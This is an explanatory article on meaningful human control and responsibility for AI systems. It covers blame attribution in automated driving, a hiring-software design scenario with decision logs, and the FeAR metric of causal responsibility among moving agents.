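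Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering, by about 1.3 standard deviations. But they felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference, and those who intervened more often did not feel measurably more responsible. George and colleagues suggest that telling people beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system may have reduced their ability to act on it. If so, drivers' acceptance of responsibility is poor evidence that they can fulfil it.

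In the simulator study, drivers rated how responsible they felt while driving, which is different from blame after a crash. The participants came from Delft's student and research community, and they knew that the automation might fail. A driver whose car has behaved well for months may not expect a failure.

### When people do take control into account

Other experiments have found that control does affect blame. In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found that people held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. When a human and a machine shared the driving and jointly caused a crash, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

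This need not conflict with the 2022 result. Zhai and colleagues varied how much of the driving the car did, whereas Beckers and colleagues kept the car the same and varied the driver's state of mind. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame to the car or its maker when the vehicle had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding it. People may allow for control that a car's design visibly removes but overlook ability that a driver loses while supervising. They would then be responding more to authority than to ability, in the ordering's terms.

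However, people sometimes blame a car's occupants even when they have no controls. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), the same three researchers ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants on crashes that injured a pedestrian. They compared the owner of a fully automated car with passengers in a driverless taxi and in an ordinary one, none of whom could control the vehicle. Participants still held occupants of the driverless cars responsible, partly because they expected these occupants to foresee possible harm. A driverless taxi's passenger has no duty to supervise it, so people seem to assign blame for foreseeable harm even without such a duty. This is a weak justification for blame, because a passenger who foresaw the danger could have done little except choose another way to travel.

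Professional roles may matter as well. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about ambulances that drive themselves. The crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals, and might be treating a patient. Even so, 21 of the 34 chose the crew as most responsible for a crash during normal driving, and 19 did for a crash during an emergency response. Eight chose the system or its manufacturer for normal driving and nine for an emergency response, and the rest chose the fire department.

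These respondents were judging people who do their own job, so hostility towards an unknown driver cannot explain the result. They trusted the vehicle less in emergencies, but 30 of the 34 named the same party in both conditions. One respondent was unwilling to switch on the automation if the driver might have to answer for an accident that happened while it was on. The questionnaire did not specify whether the crew had any chance to intervene, so the responses show whom the staff expected to answer for a crash, but not how much the crew's ability affected that judgement.

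## Designing and tracing responsibility across people and machines

A driver's or recruiter's control over an AI system depends on more than its software. An employer decides how long staff have to check the system's results, and the law may determine who can overrule those results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore treat responsibility as something to design into a whole organisation. They include training, oversight procedures and company policy in the design because these shape what people are able and allowed to do. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) makes a related point about autonomous weapons. It criticises an earlier framework for concentrating on the weapon's operator when many other people also influence the weapon, some far from where it is used.

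The third of the four properties is that people have authority and ability to match their responsibility. The other three concern where a system should operate, whether people and programs model one another well enough to work together, and whether anyone can connect an outcome to the human decisions behind it. The thirteen authors developed the properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with scenarios in automated driving and hiring, which show what the properties mean but do not test whether they work.

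### A hiring system that nobody can explain

The hiring software that scores video interviews illustrates all three properties. Candidates record answers to questions the employer wrote in advance, and the software infers traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from the answers. Its developers trained it on video interviews with the employer's current staff and on the same employees' annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go through. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them.

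The employer wants a more diverse workforce and believes that software is less prone to bias than the staff it would otherwise need to screen applicants. But the training data reflect whom its managers have rated highly. If they favoured people with a certain accent or manner, the software may favour similar candidates. Amazon halted a recruitment tool in 2018 because it discriminated against women. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses this case to argue that people cannot control a system without transparency.

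### The moral operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car's automation is designed to work. The domain may cover certain types of road and weather, for example, and a human driver is responsible outside it. The first property extends this idea to a moral operational design domain, the stated set of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which a person can use to drive nails or to injure someone but ought to use only for nails. Common sense is enough to tell these uses apart, and the user is clearly responsible unless the hammer's head comes loose. The proper uses of a complex AI system are less obvious, so designers have to write them down.

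Designers of a hiring system first have to find out which moral reasons matter and to whom, through interviews, workshops and earlier cases. An employer may care about reducing discrimination and attracting more applicants. Applicants may care about choosing how to present themselves, which is difficult if software is scoring their facial expressions. An employer who weighed these reasons might decide that the software should be allowed to rank answers by their content, but not to score faces or reject anyone by itself. The employer might also offer a human interview to candidates whose speech the software transcribes poorly.

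The designers then have to keep the system inside the boundary. Physical limits are the easiest to enforce. Geofencing keeps a drone out of a forbidden area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits. The employer could similarly block the hiring software from scoring candidates for jobs it was not built for. A rule against unfair treatment is much harder to program because people disagree about what is fair, and much of fairness is hard to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral boundaries to stay blurred, and they want people, not the AI program, to decide when to depart from them.

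### Compatible representations

The second property requires people and AI programs to have compatible representations of their tasks, their surroundings and each other's abilities. A representation may be a person's mental model or data in a program. How detailed it must be depends on its purpose. To deal safely with a pedestrian, a car might need only the person's position and path, or it might also need their age and likely intentions.

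In hiring, the crucial representation is that of competence, and a label such as "creativity" can stand for three different things. The employer may think of creativity as finding new solutions to customers' problems. The software contains only a statistical pattern that links faces, words and voices to past evaluations. A candidate may assume that she is judged on the content of her answers.

To bring them together, the employer would have to define creativity for the particular job and tell candidates the definition. Developers would then have to check whether the scores follow it. If a candidate gives the same answer with a different facial expression and her score changes, the software is responding to the wrong thing, and tracking fails. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from their behavior. They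 doubt it is enough, because people systematically depart from the rationality it assumes. A program that learned from past hiring decisions might also learn the prejudices behind them.

### Forward and backward links

The fourth property connects decisions and outcomes in both directions. The forward link holds if a person making a morally significant decision is aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a program later carries it out. The backward link holds if, for any outcome, others can readily identify the human decisions that led to it. If everyone decided conscientiously but left no record, only the forward link would hold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want tracing that people can inspect.

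A manager who sets the pass mark at 65 should therefore know roughly how many people this will reject and whether it affects some groups more than others. For the backward link, the organisation has to log its decisions about design, use and policy. *Human-controllable AI* recommends logging the input data, the algorithm's version and any human intervention for each decision a system makes. This log would show that a candidate scored 61, but not who chose a pass mark of 65 or why, so the employer needs both kinds of record.

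Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not prescribe who should do what. In an invented example, an employer might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What goes in the log | Who can answer a rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the software for this job | Head of recruitment | The moral operational design domain, with reasons and objections | Head of recruitment |
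| What competence means in this job | Hiring manager | The definition, with examples of strong and weak answers | Hiring manager |
| Which data and signals produce the score | Software supplier's engineers | Data sources, version and known weaknesses | Supplier, through the head of recruitment |
| The pass mark | Hiring manager | The reason for it and its effect on different groups | Hiring manager |
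| Whether to reject this candidate | Recruiter | Recording, score and the recruiter's own assessment | Recruiter |

In the original scenario, nobody could tell the candidate with 61 points why the company rejected her. Here, if she asks, the recruiter can watch the recording, compare it with the definition of competence and explain the result. If the software got her words wrong because of her accent, the recruiter can overturn the rejection, and the engineers can find out which version of the software to examine. If she objects to having software judge her at all, the head of recruitment should answer her instead of the recruiter, because the head of recruitment made that decision.

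This division works only if each person also has the authority and ability that the third property requires. Without them, the links could make matters worse by turning a person into a moral crumple zone. The log would identify the recruiter who confirmed the rejection, and her signed acknowledgement of responsibility would count against her, even if she had only ninety seconds to review each candidate.

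Even careful designers cannot foresee every reason that will matter. *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that people should be able to contest an AI system throughout its life, so that designers can correct what they overlooked. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a dissertation that reprints the article, adds that a challenge has to lead to changes in the system. If a hiring program is biased, for example, the fault to be corrected may lie in its data, its goal or the patterns it picks up.

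### How much control is enough

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not all four together sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and they don't say how much is enough, so the requirement rules out only systems that completely lack a property. Even the original hiring scenario has a weak link between a human decision and the outcome, because the employer sets the pass mark. The properties are more useful for comparing two designs of the same system than for certifying one of them.

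They also do not stop people from knowingly using a system unethically. An employer could decide to screen out older applicants, understand exactly how the software does so and sign the log, like the commander who knowingly deploys an unlawful weapon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept this and treat meaningful human control as one design goal among several, since it does not by itself protect human rights or the environment.

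Kuilman, whose dissertation Cavalcante Siebert co-supervised, doubts that tracing as it stands can identify the right person. Tracing tends to rely on who caused an outcome and what they knew, but designers cannot know everything that may go wrong. Kuilman argues that tracing also needs norms about who ought to be responsible. In the hiring example, the log can show that the supplier's engineers chose the training data. But nobody can tell from a record of past decisions whether the engineers or the employer should have checked the data for bias, unless somebody assigned those duties beforehand.

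### Many hands and many things

Backward links become harder to follow when many people contribute to an outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Technologies also influence one another, which creates the problem of many things. A poor microphone might blur a candidate's speech, a transcription program might then get several words wrong, and the scoring program might mark her down for her vocabulary. Each component could be working as specified, and a different person may have chosen each one.

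Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that measures of causal responsibility could help establish such links. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whatever one knew or intended. Cavalcante Siebert has since worked with Ashwin George and others at Delft on a measure for cases in which people, cars or robots move through the same space. It does not apply to hiring, which does not involve anyone blocking another's path.

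### Counting the moves an agent takes away

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure called feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR, in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*. If one agent's movement leaves another with fewer safe moves, they hold the first agent causally responsible, to some degree, for the second one's situation. In their simulation, agents move on a grid. At each step, every agent either stays put or moves one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it does not cause a collision with another agent or a wall.

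To score an agent, they compare its move with a baseline called the *move de rigueur*, the move that the norms of the situation prescribe:

FeAR = (n₀ − n₁) / n₀

Here n₀ is the number of feasible moves the affected agent would have if the actor made the baseline move, and n₁ is the number it has with the actor's actual move. The other agents' moves stay the same. The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator, in case n₀ is zero, and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

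In an invented example, a pedestrian has 10 feasible moves in the baseline case, where a delivery robot stays still, and 8 if the robot rolls forward. The robot's FeAR for rolling forward is (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2. A score of 1 means the robot left the pedestrian no feasible moves. A negative score means it left more moves open than in the baseline, which George and colleagues call courteous. The robot can have a positive score even if nobody collides.

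The choice of baseline can change a FeAR score from positive to negative. In one of the 2023 examples, an agent in a lane moves one cell towards the agent ahead, which then has 5 feasible moves. If the baseline is to stand still, the agent ahead would have had 6, so the score is 0.17. If the baseline is to move two cells forward, it would have had only 4, so the score is −0.25. FeAR is therefore not a purely causal measure, because somebody has to decide what each agent was supposed to do.

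*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to continuous movement. Instead of counting moves, it calculates the range of accelerations that avoid a collision. The paper recommends choosing baselines through a participatory process, similar to the one for defining a moral operational design domain.

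### Two agents that block the same moves

Now suppose two robots approach the pedestrian, and each blocks the same two moves. The pedestrian has 10 moves if both robots stay put and 8 if both advance. If the first robot had stayed put while the second advanced, the pedestrian would still have had 8. The first robot's score is therefore (8 − 8) / 8 = 0, and so is the second's, although together they took away two moves.

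George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, call this a causal responsibility gap, meaning that a group is causally responsible but none of its members is individually. To fill the gap, they score the group by comparing what happened with what would have happened if every member had made the baseline move. This gives the pair a score of (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2. The preprint has a misprint in the function that should keep individual scores between −1 and 1. As printed, the function would turn every score into −1.

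This kind of gap is much narrower than the one Matthias described. The robots clearly blocked the pedestrian. The gap comes from examining one agent at a time, and a better measure can remove it.

Holding every nearby agent responsible would spread responsibility too widely. For each affected agent, George and colleagues therefore look for the smallest groups that make a difference and rank them in tiers.

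1. Set aside every agent with a negative score of its own.
2. Put in the first tier each agent that takes away moves by itself. Then add the smallest groups of remaining agents that take away moves only together.
3. Put in the next tier any remaining agents or groups that take away further moves when combined with those already ranked.
4. Repeat step 3 until nobody left makes a difference.

In one of their illustrations, only one agent counts as restricting another's movement when agents are scored individually, but six do under the tiers. The first tier contains that agent and a pair, the second contains one more agent, and the third contains another pair. The tiers do not divide responsibility into shares. Where shares are needed, for instance to set penalties, George and colleagues suggest Shapley values, which average what each agent adds over all the orders in which the group could form.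 Each of the two robots would then get 0.1.

They also simulated eight agents at an intersection in three scenarios, with 250 cases each. In the "aggressive" scenario, the agents started in random places and pushed their way across. In the "directed" scenario, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and slowed down. In the "random" scenario, they started in the same places as in the directed scenario but moved in any direction. Using tiers instead of individual scores revealed the most additional agents in the aggressive scenario and the fewest in the random one. The number also fell as the affected agent's distance from the others grew.

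The tiers always contain at least as many agents as the individual scores identify, so finding more was expected. Individual scores miss the most agents in crowded, assertive traffic, where collisions are a particular concern, and this result is more informative. But the simulated agents did not learn or react to one another, and George and colleagues acknowledge that this and the grid limit how far the results apply to real traffic.

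### What FeAR leaves out

FeAR does not measure knowledge, intention or wrongdoing, on which moral responsibility also depends. A driver who blocks a cyclist's escape on purpose gets the same score as one who could not have seen the cyclist. George and colleagues propose using FeAR to search large sets of traffic data for cases that deserve closer scrutiny. These omissions matter less for that task than they would for assigning blame.

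The measure also covers only a short period of interaction and ignores earlier choices. Suppose an engineer programmed both delivery robots to pass within half a metre of pedestrians. The score of 0.2 belongs to the robots, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue cannot bear responsibility. The calculation leaves out the engineer because she was not on the pavement. To trace responsibility from the robots to her, an investigator would need a backward link, such as a record of who chose the distance.
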